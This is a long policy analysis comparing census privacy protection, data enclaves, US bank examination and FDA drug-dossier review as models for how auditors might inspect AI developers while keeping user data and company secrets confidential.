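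In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) reconstructed individual records from 34 of the 180 sets of tables. For one block in Yankton, South Dakota, they needed only three tables. The first showed a single resident, who was white, the second showed a white man aged 25 to 29, and the third showed one non-Hispanic person. Together, these tables gave the resident's complete record. For larger blocks, the team treated every published number as an equation and had software search for a set of records that satisfied them all.

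This gave them a block, sex, age, race and ethnicity for each of 308.7 million people. Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, had objected that a practically infinite number of reconstructions would fit the tables. Abowd and colleagues had begun studying a similar concern in early 2019, and they calculated how much any two reconstructions could differ. With ages grouped into 38 bands, 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, had only one possible reconstruction. An outsider could identify these blocks from public data alone, and so would know which reconstructed records to trust.

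The team then compared the reconstruction with the confidential census answers. They found that 91.9% of records agreed when ages were compared in bands, but 46.6% agreed when exact ages were compared, because most of the block tables gave only bands.

To put names to the records, the researchers linked them to commercial files of names, addresses, sexes and birth dates. They linked 166 million people and confirmed the whole record, including race and ethnicity, for 68 million, or 41%. They also simulated an attacker with accurate information by taking the same details from the census itself. That attacker linked 268 million people and was right about 209 million, or 78%.

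### How much was guesswork?

Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, had already criticized an earlier account of this work. The Bureau had reported that 46.48% of its reconstructed people matched a real person on the same block by exact age, sex, race and ethnicity, but had not estimated how many matches random guessing would produce.

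Ruggles and Van Riper filled 10,000 simulated blocks with people of realistic ages and sexes, then drew new age and sex combinations at random and checked whether anyone on the block matched. They found a match 52.6% of the time, since a large block has somebody of almost every age. Guessing that everyone has the most common race and ethnicity on their block would be right 77.8% of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives 40.9%, not far below the Census Bureau's figure. They added that census answers are not very sensitive, and that voter and property records often contain the same facts.

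Abowd and colleagues replied that this simulation could match several invented people to the same resident, whereas their own method used each resident only once. More importantly, they argued that guessing works only for people who resemble their neighbours. They used the commercial files to compare the reconstruction with two methods of guessing. The right-hand column covers people whose race or ethnicity differed from the most common one on their block, who were the only person there of their sex and age band, and whose block had only one possible solution.

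| How the attacker infers race and ethnicity | Correct among all linked people | Correct among these unusual residents |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructed records | 41.2% | 95.4% |
| Guess the commonest on the block | 45.9% | 3.3% |
| Guess in proportion to the block's population | 39.9% | 20.9% |

Ruggles and Van Riper were right that the national match rates proved very little, and one of the guessers beats the reconstruction in the first column. But the second column is hard to explain by chance. With accurate names and ages, the attacker correctly inferred the race and ethnicity of 2.3 million such residents, under 1% of the population. The harm from this disclosure is probably small, because neighbours can often see a person's race and ethnicity. Abowd and colleagues suggest that other tables could expose same-sex marriages or adopted children, but they did not test this.

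### Adding noise

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a published result can depend on one person's data. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one person is missing from D′. A randomised procedure M satisfies the definition if, for every set S of possible results:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

The same must hold with D and D′ exchanged. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. With ε = 0.5, no result can be more than about 1.65 times as likely with the person's data as without it.

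The usual way to achieve this for a count is to add random noise from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical around zero and makes small errors common and large ones rare. Its width is:

noise scale = sensitivity ÷ ε

Sensitivity is the most that one person could change the true answer. If someone asks how many of 10,000 employees earn more than $60,000, one person can change the count by at most one, so the sensitivity is 1. The noise scale is the sensitivity divided by ε, so with ε = 0.5 it is 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2. Noise at that scale stays within 6 of zero about 95% of the time. If the true count is 4,000, the agency might publish 4,003, then 3,996 when an attacker asks again with one employee left out. The difference of seven reveals almost nothing about that employee's salary. An error of six hardly matters in a count of 4,000, but it would make a count taken over ten people useless.

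Repeated questions weaken the protection. If the agency answered the same question 100 times with fresh noise, an attacker could average the answers and recover the true count almost exactly. The ε values add up, so 100 answers at 0.5 each come to 50, which is no protection at all. The agency therefore fixes a total, the privacy budget, and divides it among the questions. With a budget of 1 for simple counts:

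| Questions | ε for each | Noise scale | 95% of errors fall within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 10 | 30 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 100 | 300 |

Once researchers have used up the budget, the agency has to refuse further questions. That is awkward for an auditor, whose best questions often come from earlier answers. The budget also has to cover everyone who might pool their results. In *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026) know of no data protection authority that has set a value for the budget.

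The Census Bureau used differential privacy for the 2020 census. When Abowd and colleagues applied the 2020 system to the 2010 data and repeated their attack, the attack's accuracy on the unusual residents fell from 95% to 22%, about as good as proportional guessing. Swapping half of all households to new locations reduced it only to 76%.

The noise made the tables less accurate, which angered many of the people who use them. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order that took effect in June, bars the Bureau from adding noise to its statistics. The Bureau must instead coarsen them, for instance by rounding or by merging areas, and may suppress figures only as a last resort. The privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines, in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, predicts that future releases will be either useless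 compared with past ones or very unsafe. By August, the Bureau had indefinitely delayed one year's results from its largest household survey, according to APDU's *Explaining Department Administrative Order* (2026), a briefing from an association of data users. The Bureau is still legally required to keep people's data confidential, so it now has to protect them mainly by publishing less information.

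### User logs and company secrets

Minimum counts and noise hide one person among many, so they suit a developer's logs of public use. Suppose an auditor wants to report how many of a million users asked a model to write malware. With ε = 0.5, the published number would usually be within 6 of the truth. The auditor should count users rather than conversations, because one user might have had 200 conversations. Protecting that user in a count of conversations would take 200 times as much noise, for an error of up to about 1,200.

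However, these tools work badly for the rare events that safety auditors often look for. If an auditor searches three million transcripts and finds three cover-ups, noise could easily change the count to zero or nine, and a minimum count of five would stop the auditor from reporting it at all. The checker would need to make an exception, which is easy to justify for logs of internal use, where a bare count puts no member of the public at risk, but harder when the three transcripts belong to three customers.

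A developer's secrets are mostly facts about the data as a whole rather than any one record. Statistical agencies do not try to hide such facts. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7% of residents described themselves as white alone in 2020, so anyone can guess a resident's race with high confidence. Abowd and colleagues do not count this as a breach, because the guess would be just as good if that resident had never answered the census. Differential privacy is designed to allow such conclusions.

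For example, noise that protects each training document would barely obscure the total computation that a developer used to train a model. Engineers estimate this total as 6 × weights × tokens of training text, which gives 6 × 10²⁵ operations for a trillion weights and 10 trillion tokens. Removing one document of 1,000 tokens lowers the total by 6 × 10¹⁵. If no document is longer than that, noise that protects every document at ε = 1 has a scale of one ten-billionth of the total, so a competitor could treat the published figure as exact.

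The auditor could instead treat the whole developer as the individual to protect, but the noise would have to be as large as the differences between developers, which would make the figure useless. The cell rules would also block a report on one developer, because it is a cell with one firm in it. Even a total for six developers, which passes a minimum count of five, might fail a dominance rule if one of them uses far more computation for training than the rest.

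Coarsening a figure is more useful. An auditor can report that a training run exceeded 10²⁵ operations without giving the total, and that may be all a regulator needs to know. A training method is harder to coarsen because it isn't a number. The auditor can describe it vaguely or leave it out, and either way a person has to judge which details would help a competitor.

### Checking models and transcripts

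An auditor may also want to take out a trained model. For instance, an auditor might train a small lie detector on the developer's transcripts and activations, as Goyal and colleagues did with open models, and want to keep it for later audits. Researchers who train models on health records inside data enclaves have the same difficulty. In 2021, *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* reported that these enclaves had no mature process for checking models, which are too complex to check by eye.

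Since then, researchers have developed checks based on simulated attacks. The most common is membership inference, in which a tester guesses from the model's behavior on a record whether that record was in its training data. If the guesses are much better than chance, the model is leaking. The software in *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (2022) also checks for risky settings before training, so that researchers don't spend weeks on a model they can't take out of the enclave. Finland's health data authority relies more on paperwork. Brännvall and colleagues report that it has applicants complete a questionnaire about the model, and that attack testing is one of many questions on it.

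A failed attack is weak evidence of safety. Brännvall and colleagues give the example of a test that wrongly flags one record in 1,000. If testers run it on 1,000 training records, it will flag about one even if nothing leaks, so a few real leaks would not stand out. A good average can also hide a bad result for one unusual person. Brännvall and colleagues want testers to try each method first on models with known leaks, to find the smallest leak it can detect.

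For an auditor's lie detector, the risk depends on its size. Brännvall and colleagues describe a hospital that wants to release a model with a handful of coefficients, trained on data from several thousand patients, and argue that documentation alone should be enough. A detector that reads 10,000 activations has at least 10,000 coefficients. If the auditor trained it on 3,000 transcripts, it has enough coefficients to memorise some of them, so a checker should test it with attacks before releasing it. These attacks look for leaks about individual records, so a detector that passes could still contain clues about how the developer's model works.

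Enclaves have no agreed rule for releasing free text. According to Brännvall and colleagues, the handbook that many output checkers use covers tables, graphs and regressions, but not machine-learning models or the text they write. A transcript of one conversation is a single record, so its details are not averaged with other people's. Deleting names helps less than it used to, because language models can now match anonymous text to outside information about its author on a large scale. A user who mentions a rare illness, a small town and a recent divorce may be easy to identify.

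Human review is slow. A 60-kilobyte transcript has about 10,000 words and takes about 40 minutes to read, so reading 10,000 such transcripts would take one person more than three years of full-time work. An AI model could read them much faster, but someone would still have to measure what it misses. For most findings, the auditor can avoid the problem by taking only counts and categories out of the enclave, or by reproducing the behaviour in an invented setting and publishing that transcript instead. If a finding depends on the exact wording of a real conversation, the checker has to read the conversation line by line, looking for the developer's secrets and for clues to the user's identity.

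## Bank examination: full access in exchange for secrecy

A data enclave withholds records and publishes results once staff have checked them. By contrast, an American bank examiner may look at anything in the bank, but almost nothing she writes about it is published. The bank itself may not show her report to a customer or a journalist.

### From the first request to a public order

Three federal agencies examine banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the Treasury, charters and examines national banks. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, examine most other banks alongside state regulators. Under 12 U.S.C. 481, an examiner of a national bank can make "a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank" and question its officers under oath. The examiner doesn't need evidence of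 wrongdoing to start. The law also lets examiners inspect a bank's affiliates as far as necessary to show their dealings with the bank, so it can't hide a deal in a sister company.

Most banks get a full examination every 12 months, or every 18 if they are small and well run. Suppose a bank has lent heavily to the owners of office buildings. The examiner asks in advance for the bank's loan list, lending policies, board minutes and internal audits. She then reads a sample of loan files, including large loans, late ones and a few that the bank considers healthy. If the bank expects full repayment of a $20 million loan secured on a half-empty building, she can tell it to classify the loan as doubtful and set money aside for the loss.

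At the end she rates the bank from 1 (best) to 5 on each of six things: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. The initials give the system its name, CAMELS. The bank also gets an overall rating and a list of findings, which the agencies call matters requiring attention. If it does not fix the problems, the regulator can apply more pressure:

| Step | What it means for the bank | Who knows |
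|---|---|---|
| Finding | A written instruction to fix a problem, usually by a set date | The bank and its regulators |
| Lower rating | Dearer deposit insurance, and often no mergers | The bank and its regulators |
| Informal agreement | The board signs a list of commitments | The bank and its regulators |
| Formal order | The commitments become legally binding, with fines for breaking them | Normally the public |

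Regulators can also remove executives and, in the worst cases, end a bank's deposit insurance, which few banks would survive. They seldom need to go that far and handle most problems through the private steps alone, so the public sees only a small part of what examiners find.

The largest banks have resident examiners, who work there all year and often have desks in the building. They attend meetings, receive the bank's regular internal reports and learn who actually makes the decisions. Anthropic has compared the outside evaluators it lets in to these examiners.

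Bank examiners can still miss a great deal. In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades made by its chief investment office in London. The *New York Times* reported that year that about 40 examiners from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and 70 OCC staff were based at the bank, but none in that office. A Senate investigation later found that the bank had stopped including the unit's results in some of its routine reports to the OCC, and that the OCC had not noticed. The examiners had a legal right to the figures throughout, but they had to realise the figures were missing and ask for them.

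### What the law keeps secret, and why

Confidential supervisory information is what a regulator learns or writes while examining a bank. It includes ratings, findings, letters about them and the examiners' notes. Several laws and rules protect it.

Under the OCC's current rules, an examination report belongs to the agency even when the bank holds it. This gives the OCC a legal basis for demanding the report back and controlling who else sees it. A bank may share the report with its directors and employees and, where business requires, with its lawyers, auditors and some consultants. It needs the OCC's permission to share it with almost anyone else, according to OCC (2026), which proposes relaxing these limits. Under the proposal, if a bank gave the OCC a copy of its own business plan, that copy would be confidential supervisory information, but the bank could still do as it likes with the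 original.

The ban on a bank disclosing its own rating protects the weakest banks, which voluntary disclosure would expose almost as surely as compulsory disclosure. Banks with a 1 would presumably advertise it, and depositors would then assume that any silent bank had a 2 or worse. Banks with a 2 would publish to show that they didn't have a 3, and so on down the scale, until silence meant a 5. The ban also protects a bank from suppliers or lenders who might otherwise insist on seeing the report before doing business with it.

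Examiners face criminal penalties for leaks. 18 U.S.C. 1906 makes it a crime for an examiner to tell unauthorised people the names of a bank's borrowers or the collateral for its loans. This protects the bank's customers, who have no part in the examination, like the users in an AI developer's logs. Prosecutors have also treated leaked supervisory papers as stolen government property under 18 U.S.C. 641, and the agency's claim to own the papers is important to that charge.

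Two further rules cover open requests for the information. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, but Exemption 8 lets agencies withhold material related to bank examinations. Without it, a competitor or short seller could request a bank's file. In court, the bank examination privilege protects regulators' opinions and recommendations, so that examiners can write frankly without worrying about how their words might be used at trial. It generally does not cover facts, and a judge can override it if a litigant's need is strong enough. The privilege belongs to the regulator, so a bank can't waive it, even when the report would help the bank's own defence.

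The last rule lets a bank show privileged documents to its regulator without losing the privilege against others. Suppose a bank's lawyers write a memo concluding that some of its mortgage fees were probably illegal. Attorney-client privilege normally lets the bank keep that memo from customers who sue. But somebody who shows a privileged document to an outsider usually loses the privilege against everyone. K&L Gates, a law firm, cites a 2012 appeals court decision that joined most other courts in applying this even when the outsider is the government. Mondaq's *Disclosure of Privileged Communications and Work Product to Regulators* describes a case in which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had given privileged papers to a Defense Department audit agency. MIT argued that it had no choice, but the court held that the disclosure was voluntary because MIT had chosen to become a defence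 contractor.

For banks, 12 U.S.C. 1828(x) reverses that result. A bank that gives information to a banking regulator during supervision keeps any privilege it had against everyone else, so the customers who are suing can't demand the memo just because an examiner has read it. According to Lathrop GPM's *Commercial Financial Services Brief*, the statute is meant to spare banks from choosing between mandatory disclosure and the privilege. No such statute protects an AI developer that shows a similar memo to a private auditor, so its lawyers would have good reason to object.

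Lawyers disagree about whether the examiner can insist on seeing the memo. JD Supra's *What's Privilege Got to Do With It* advises that bank regulators can interview a bank's in-house lawyers in full and examine their records. NYU's *Banking Regulators' Examination Authority Does Not Override Attorney-Client Privilege* takes the opposite view. The non-waiver rule makes the dispute less bitter than it could be, because a bank that hands over the memo loses much less.

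### The examiner who moved to Goldman Sachs

In 2014, a former examiner at the New York Fed, which supervises much of Wall Street, joined a Goldman Sachs group that advises other banks. A friend still at the New York Fed sent him confidential documents, about 35 of them on about 20 occasions, according to the New York State banking regulator's 2015 order against Goldman. Some concerned a bank he had examined, which was now a Goldman client. The New York Fed had warned him in writing not to work for that bank until February 2015, but Goldman assigned him to work for it anyway.

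He was caught after he passed a document to colleagues. Goldman fired him and told the regulators. The bank paid $50 million to New York State and agreed not to take on certain consulting work there for three years. In 2016 it paid another $36.3 million to the Federal Reserve. According to the Federal Reserve, Goldman staff had been using confidential supervisory information in sales presentations since at least 2012.

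Both men pleaded guilty to misdemeanour theft of government property. The former examiner got two years' probation, a $5,000 fine and 300 hours of community service. His friend got one year's probation, a $2,000 fine and 200 hours. The Federal Reserve also banned both men from banking for life, which was probably a much worse punishment for people in their line of work than the fines. Goldman's two payments came to $86.3 million, slightly less than its average daily revenue in 2015.

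The case shows how much the system relies on people with access to keep secrets. The friend was entitled to see the papers at work, and nothing stopped him from passing them on. Terminals like those in the census research centres would have made it harder for him to send documents, but he could still have described what was in them.

### The regulator's stolen email

In February 2025, the OCC discovered that intruders had got into its email system. It told Congress in April that the intruders had accessed highly sensitive information about the financial condition of banks. Bloomberg reported that they had been reading the email of about 100 officials since mid-2023 and had access to roughly 150,000 messages.

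The OCC supervises about 1,000 banks, and their own security could not protect information they had already sent it. JPMorgan Chase and BNY, two of the largest, reduced the information they sent the OCC electronically. A bank can do little more than that, because it can't refuse examination or quickly switch to a regulator with better security.

The regulators did not respond until July 2026. The *Statement regarding Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach* (2026), from the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC, sets out a common procedure for files such as network diagrams, detailed results of break-in tests and succession plans. The bank says which files it considers highly sensitive, and the examiner decides whether she agrees. If she does, she can read them at the bank or on the bank's systems, or accept a redacted version or a summary. She can still take a copy for the official record if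 her superiors approve.

The agencies also promised to tell banks about a serious breach within 72 hours. Banks must report their own serious breaches to regulators within 36 hours. Pape (2026) points out in *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks* that a binding rule requires this of banks, while the regulators' promise is in a memo that nobody can enforce. The 72 hours start only once the agency has reason to believe that a breach has occurred and has identified the affected banks. The promise would not have helped banks during the well over a year that the OCC's intruders went unnoticed.

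BPI, the large banks' lobby group, welcomed the procedure as "more secure and practical". SIFMA, a securities trade group, wants to go further. Its 2026 guide, *Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators*, recommends that regulators use bank-controlled access for most sensitive files of every kind. It also recommends that banks share unannounced merger plans only orally or with extra protection, and that the results of break-in tests not leave the bank at all. It concludes that the harm to a firm from a leaked succession plan "outweighs any examiner's need-to-know".

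Bank-controlled access is sensible for a network diagram, which an examiner can usually assess by looking at it, but it has drawbacks that the guide largely omits. SIFMA recommends systems that record what examiners view, which would let a bank see which loans have attracted attention and prepare its answers. An AI auditor risks the same reverse leak by running private tests on a developer's machines. An oral briefing is worse, since the examiner may have no document to point to if the bank later changes its account. A bank that wants to hide a problem also has a strong incentive to call the relevant file highly sensitive, whereas the regulators' version at least leaves that decision to the examiner.

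### The findings at Silicon Valley Bank

Confidential information got out in the Goldman and OCC cases. Silicon Valley Bank raised the opposite concern, because the secrecy held until the bank failed.

Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies and their investors. It had put much of their money into long-term bonds when interest rates were low, and the bonds lost value when rates rose in 2022. About 94% of its deposits were above the insurance limit, so its customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. On March 8, 2023, it announced a loss on bond sales and a plan to raise capital. According to a letter from the Senate Banking Committee, depositors withdrew about $40 billion the next day and were expected to ask for another $100 billion on March 10, when California's regulator closed the bank.

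Examiners had 31 open findings against Silicon Valley Bank when it failed, about three times as many as its peers had, according to Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*. EconoTimes' *BIS publishes speech on failures in Silicon Valley Bank oversight* (2026) reports that, over a longer period, Federal Reserve supervisors raised 54 matters requiring attention but never ordered the bank to change the bond holdings that caused its failure. They began work on an informal agreement in the summer of 2022 and had not finished it by March 2023. Depositors and shareholders knew none of this until April 2023, when the Federal Reserve published a review that included the bank's confidential supervisory information.

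Publishing the findings might not have saved the bank, because the most important fact was already public. The bank's accounts showed that the bonds it planned to hold until they matured were worth about $15 billion less than it had paid, while its total equity was about $16 billion. Most depositors either hadn't read the accounts or weren't worried. They could not see that supervisors had been criticising the bank's management for months without getting it to change. Publishing that would have revealed as much about the supervisors' ineffectiveness as about the bank's problems.

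Officials still disagree about why the supervisors were slow. Michael Barr, who led the Federal Reserve's 2023 review, found that supervision had lacked "sufficient force and urgency" and partly blamed looser rules for banks of this size. In 2026, the Federal Reserve hired a consultancy, Starling Trust Sciences, to review the supervision again. In its initial findings in September, the firm blamed a "culture of risk aversion" and scattered decision-making rather than deregulation, according to Law360's *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says*.

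Campbell (2026) notes in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* that those findings came from a reassessment of three earlier government reviews, so they were more a new interpretation than new evidence. The second report, on November 30, drew on interviews with current and former officials. According to CFi.CN's *美联储报告揭SVB利率风险监管失职根源* (2026), it found that supervisors had known about the bank's serious weaknesses for months, but that none of their activity had dealt with the central one, interest-rate risk. The final report is due in early 2027.

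Campbell (2026), in *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*, reports doubts that the new review will stay out of politics, and a July letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) asked the Federal Reserve's inspector general to examine whether the review was a waste of public money. But Barr's review and Starling's agree that the examiners had found serious problems and failed to get them fixed, so more access would not have helped them.

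### When examiners go easy on the bank

One explanation for weak supervision is regulatory capture, in which officials come to see things the way the industry they regulate does. This can happen without bribery, since a resident examiner may spend more time with the bank's staff than with her own agency, depend on them for explanations, and hope to work at the bank one day.

In 2009, the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much before the financial crisis. He interviewed about two dozen people and described a culture in which staff deferred to banks, sought consensus and were afraid to speak up. One supervisor told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Beim recommended hiring people who would argue, even if some of them proved difficult. His report was confidential until a commission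 investigating the crisis published it in 2011.

The New York Fed then hired specialists to challenge banks more forcefully. One of them, a lawyer named Carmen Segarra, joined its team at Goldman Sachs in late 2011 and was dismissed after seven months. She said she had refused to soften a finding that Goldman lacked a proper policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied this and said it dismissed her because of her performance. A court dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds without deciding who was right.

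She had also secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* broadcast parts of the recordings in 2014. In one case, her boss called a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander "legal but shady". The team planned to press Goldman about it but raised the matter rather gently, and one examiner worried afterwards that too much criticism might discourage the firm from disclosing such things in future.

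He had a point, since examiners depend on banks to volunteer information nobody has asked for. But an examiner who wants a bank to keep talking has a reason not to use what it tells her. The recordings show how this can happen among people who are all trying to do their jobs, but not how common it was, because they cover only a few meetings on one team, chosen by someone in a dispute with her employer. The secrecy rules exist to prevent disclosures like these recordings, without which the public would have heard nothing of the meetings.

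Regulators use several remedies, and each has a gap or a cost:

- Rotation moves examiners to another bank before they become too attached to the first. The OCC limits the examiner in charge of a large bank to five years. If it takes a year to learn how such a bank works, a five-year posting loses a fifth of the time to learning, and a two-year posting would lose half.
- A cooling-off rule bars a senior examiner from working for a bank for a year after leaving the agency, if she had been responsible for it for at least two of her last twelve months. She can be fined up to $250,000 and banned from the industry for up to five years. The former examiner at Goldman was free to join the firm because he had examined a different bank. In 2016, the Federal Reserve extended its restrictions to more of its staff.
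- Bans on financial ties stop examiners from taking gifts or most loans from banks they examine, and ethics rules restrict their ownership of bank shares. These rules are easy to check. They do nothing about an examiner who simply likes the people she works with.
- Comparison across banks lets staff at headquarters see whether one resident team is unusually lenient. It works only if they have the authority to overrule that team.

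The evidence that examiners differ in toughness is better than the evidence that job prospects explain the difference. Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi studied American banks that state and federal examiners take turns examining on a fixed schedule (*Inconsistent Regulators*, 2014). Because both examine the same banks, differences between banks can't explain the differences in their ratings. Federal examiners downgraded banks about twice as often, and states with more lenient examiners had more bank failures. But the researchers found no support for the idea that state examiners went easy on banks in the hope of being hired by them. Differences in resources and state examiners' greater concern for the local economy explained some of the gap.

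This suggests that a body that sends auditors into AI developers may gain more from occasionally having a second team examine the same developer than from adding another rule about future employment, because a second team can reveal leniency whatever its cause.

### What secrecy achieves and what it hides

Supervisors defend secrecy on two main grounds. The first is that it encourages candour. A bank must hand over whatever the examiner requests, but she may not know what to request, and a loan officer who expects his remarks to become public will say as little as he can. Examiners may also soften written criticism if publishing it could cause a panic. The second is that secrecy reduces the risk of a run. A bank lends out most of its deposits, so even a sound one can fail if enough customers withdraw money at once, and news of a poor rating might prompt them to do so.

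The fear of runs is reasonable, as Silicon Valley Bank's last two days show. But a run depends partly on what people expect to happen next. In May 2009, during the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve published stress test results for 19 of the country's largest banks, which showed that ten of them needed about $75 billion more capital in total. The government had promised to supply the capital if investors would not, and no run followed. Publishing a poor rating without such a promise would be much more dangerous.

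It is harder to judge how much candour secrecy produces. Examiners and bankers both believe that secrecy makes banks more candid, and the argument is plausible, but nobody can easily count what bankers would have withheld without it. JPMorgan's missing reports show that a bank may not be candid even when the law protects everything it says.

The main objection is that the same secrecy protects the regulator. If examiners find a problem and do nothing, the only outsiders who know are the bank's executives, who are unlikely to complain. Formal orders are public, but the public sees nothing if the regulator is too timid to issue one. Outsiders therefore learn about failures of supervision mainly after a collapse or a leak. They learn even less about its successes, since nobody announces that an examiner prevented a disaster. This makes it hard to tell whether the system works well overall.

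Bank regulators could disclose more about their own work without exposing the banks they examine. An agency could publish how many findings are overdue across all large banks, and by how long, without naming any bank. It could also publish its file on a bank after the bank has failed, when disclosure can no longer cause a run on it. The Federal Reserve did so for Silicon Valley Bank within seven weeks of its failure. A rule requiring publication would be better than relying on the agency to volunteer evidence of its own mistakes.

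### The 2026 proposals

Regulators have started to question this balance. In January 2026, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argued that banks need to share more of this information to manage their risks, according to Dinsmore's *FDIC Moves to Modernize Confidential Information Disclosure Rules*. The FDIC proposed looser rules in June, as Orrick's *FDIC proposes expanded sharing of confidential information without prior approval* (2026) describes, and the OCC followed in August. Both comment periods closed on October 5.

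The OCC now believes that its rules put too much weight on confidentiality. Its proposal would let banks share confidential supervisory information without permission in six situations, with conditions on most of them:

- A bank could show it to a company that provides it with services, if that company is incorporated in the United States, has a business need and signs a confidentiality agreement. The bank would keep a log of the general categories it had shared.
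- A bank negotiating a merger could show it to at most three potential partners, each of which would have to give up any right to sue the OCC over errors in it.
- A bank hiring a senior executive could show it to one candidate at a time for each post, with its board's approval.
- Trade associations and nonprofits could receive anonymised information to publish in aggregate, according to Sidley's *OCC Proposes Easing Non-Public Information Disclosure Rules and Removing Criminal Penalty References*.

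The proposal would also remove the warning about criminal penalties from the OCC's rules. The agency argues that the warning discourages lawful sharing and that recent court decisions have cast doubt on when prosecutors could use the theft statute, under which both men in the Goldman case were convicted. It would expect to refer leaks to prosecutors only in extraordinary circumstances. If other regulators took the same view, a future leaker would mainly risk losing his career.

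The OCC presents accountability as one of its aims, but most of the new recipients would be the bank's own business partners. The public would gain mainly from a provision on old files. The OCC would release any requested record at least 25 years old unless an exemption applied and it had good cause to refuse. It reasons that most of the people involved will have left by then and the criticisms will be out of date. A historian could request an examination letter from March 2023 in March 2048. The letter would help them understand how supervision works, but it would come far too late to hold anybody responsible.

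Regulators are also changing what examiners may criticise. In a July speech published by the Federal Reserve, Bowman concluded from the Silicon Valley Bank case that "more findings do not equal better supervision". In August, the OCC and FDIC told their examiners to concentrate on material financial risks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). Fewer distractions might well have helped Silicon Valley Bank's examiners, who divided their attention among dozens of matters while the bonds lost value.

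The Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has asked regulators to drop the new limits, warning that they could hinder oversight of risks that AI makes worse, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. A weak security control may cause a bank no losses until somebody exploits it, so an examiner who must first show a material financial risk could find it harder to insist on a repair.

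## Drug-dossier review: the regulator reruns the analysis

A drug company must hand over its evidence before it may sell a drug, whereas a bank examiner arrives when the bank is already operating and has to work out which records to ask for. In the United States, the company submits its evidence to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in a dossier that can run to hundreds of thousands of pages. FDA staff read the company's conclusions and also recalculate the main results from the records of individual patients.

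### One drug's route through the FDA

Suppose a company wants to sell a new arthritis drug. Its dossier has five modules, a layout that European and Japanese regulators also use.

| Module | Contents | What the American public eventually sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forms and the proposed label | The final label |
| 2 | Summaries of the other modules | The FDA's comments on them |
| 3 | Ingredients, manufacturing process, quality tests | Very little |
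| 4 | Laboratory and animal studies | The FDA's assessment |
| 5 | Human trials, with data on each patient | The FDA's assessment, without the patient data |

The patient-level data list each person's treatment, test results and side effects, and when and why anyone dropped out. An FDA statistician can use them to rerun the company's analysis and then try her own.

Dropouts are a good reason for the regulator to rerun the analysis. Say 200 people took the drug and 200 took a placebo. Side effects made 40 people quit the drug, and 96 of the 160 who stayed on it improved. Ten people left the placebo group, and 95 of the remaining 190 improved. Among those who finished, 60% improved on the drug and 50% on the placebo, and a report could give only that comparison without stating anything false. If the statistician counts everyone who left as a failure, the rates are 48% and 47.5%, and the benefit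 almost disappears.

In 2000 an article in the medical journal *JAMA* reported that the arthritis drug celecoxib caused fewer ulcers than older painkillers over six months. The two trials behind the article had run for a year or longer. The FDA's reviewers had all the data and found no clear advantage in serious ulcer complications over the full period. Doctors who relied on the journal learned this only when the FDA posted its reviews for a public meeting in 2001.

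Reanalysis is of limited use if somebody made the data up, so inspectors visit some of the clinics that ran the trials and compare patients' original medical records with the dossier. In 2002 they investigated a trial of the antibiotic Ketek in about 24,000 patients. The doctor who had enrolled the most patients, more than 400, had fabricated records, and she later went to prison. A statistician might have noticed odd patterns in her numbers but could not have proved fraud from them. In early 2003, FDA managers let a committee of outside advisers discuss the trial without telling them about the fraud. The FDA did not rely on the trial when it approved Ketek in 2004.

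Other inspectors go to the factory to see whether the company can make the drug the way module 3 describes. They read the records of individual batches, including the ones that failed.

Meanwhile, the reviewers send the company questions, often giving it only days to answer. The FDA aims to decide on an ordinary application for a new active ingredient within about a year of receiving it. If the company submits a major new analysis during the review, the agency can take another three months. If the reviewers are not satisfied at the end, the FDA sends a complete response letter, in effect a rejection, which lists the problems and often how to fix them.

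All this takes many skilled people. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* that the agency is still short of staff after a mass exodus in 2025.

### What keeps the reviewers quiet

Two federal laws make it a crime for FDA staff to leak a company's secrets. Section 301(j) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act forbids anyone to reveal a trade secret obtained through the agency's powers, or to use it for their own advantage. A first offence is punishable by up to a year in prison. The Trade Secrets Act covers a wider range of business information, and an official convicted under it also loses their job. The FDA cites both laws on its *Complete Response Letters* web page to explain why it redacts its rejection letters.

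Conflict-of-interest rules address the risk that reviewers will profit from confidential information without disclosing it to anyone. Reviewers, their spouses and their minor children generally may not own shares in drug companies. A former reviewer may work for a drug company but may never represent it before the government on an application she handled. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses drugs for the European Union, has similar rules for its staff and outside experts. It revised them in May 2025 and reports each year on how it applied them.

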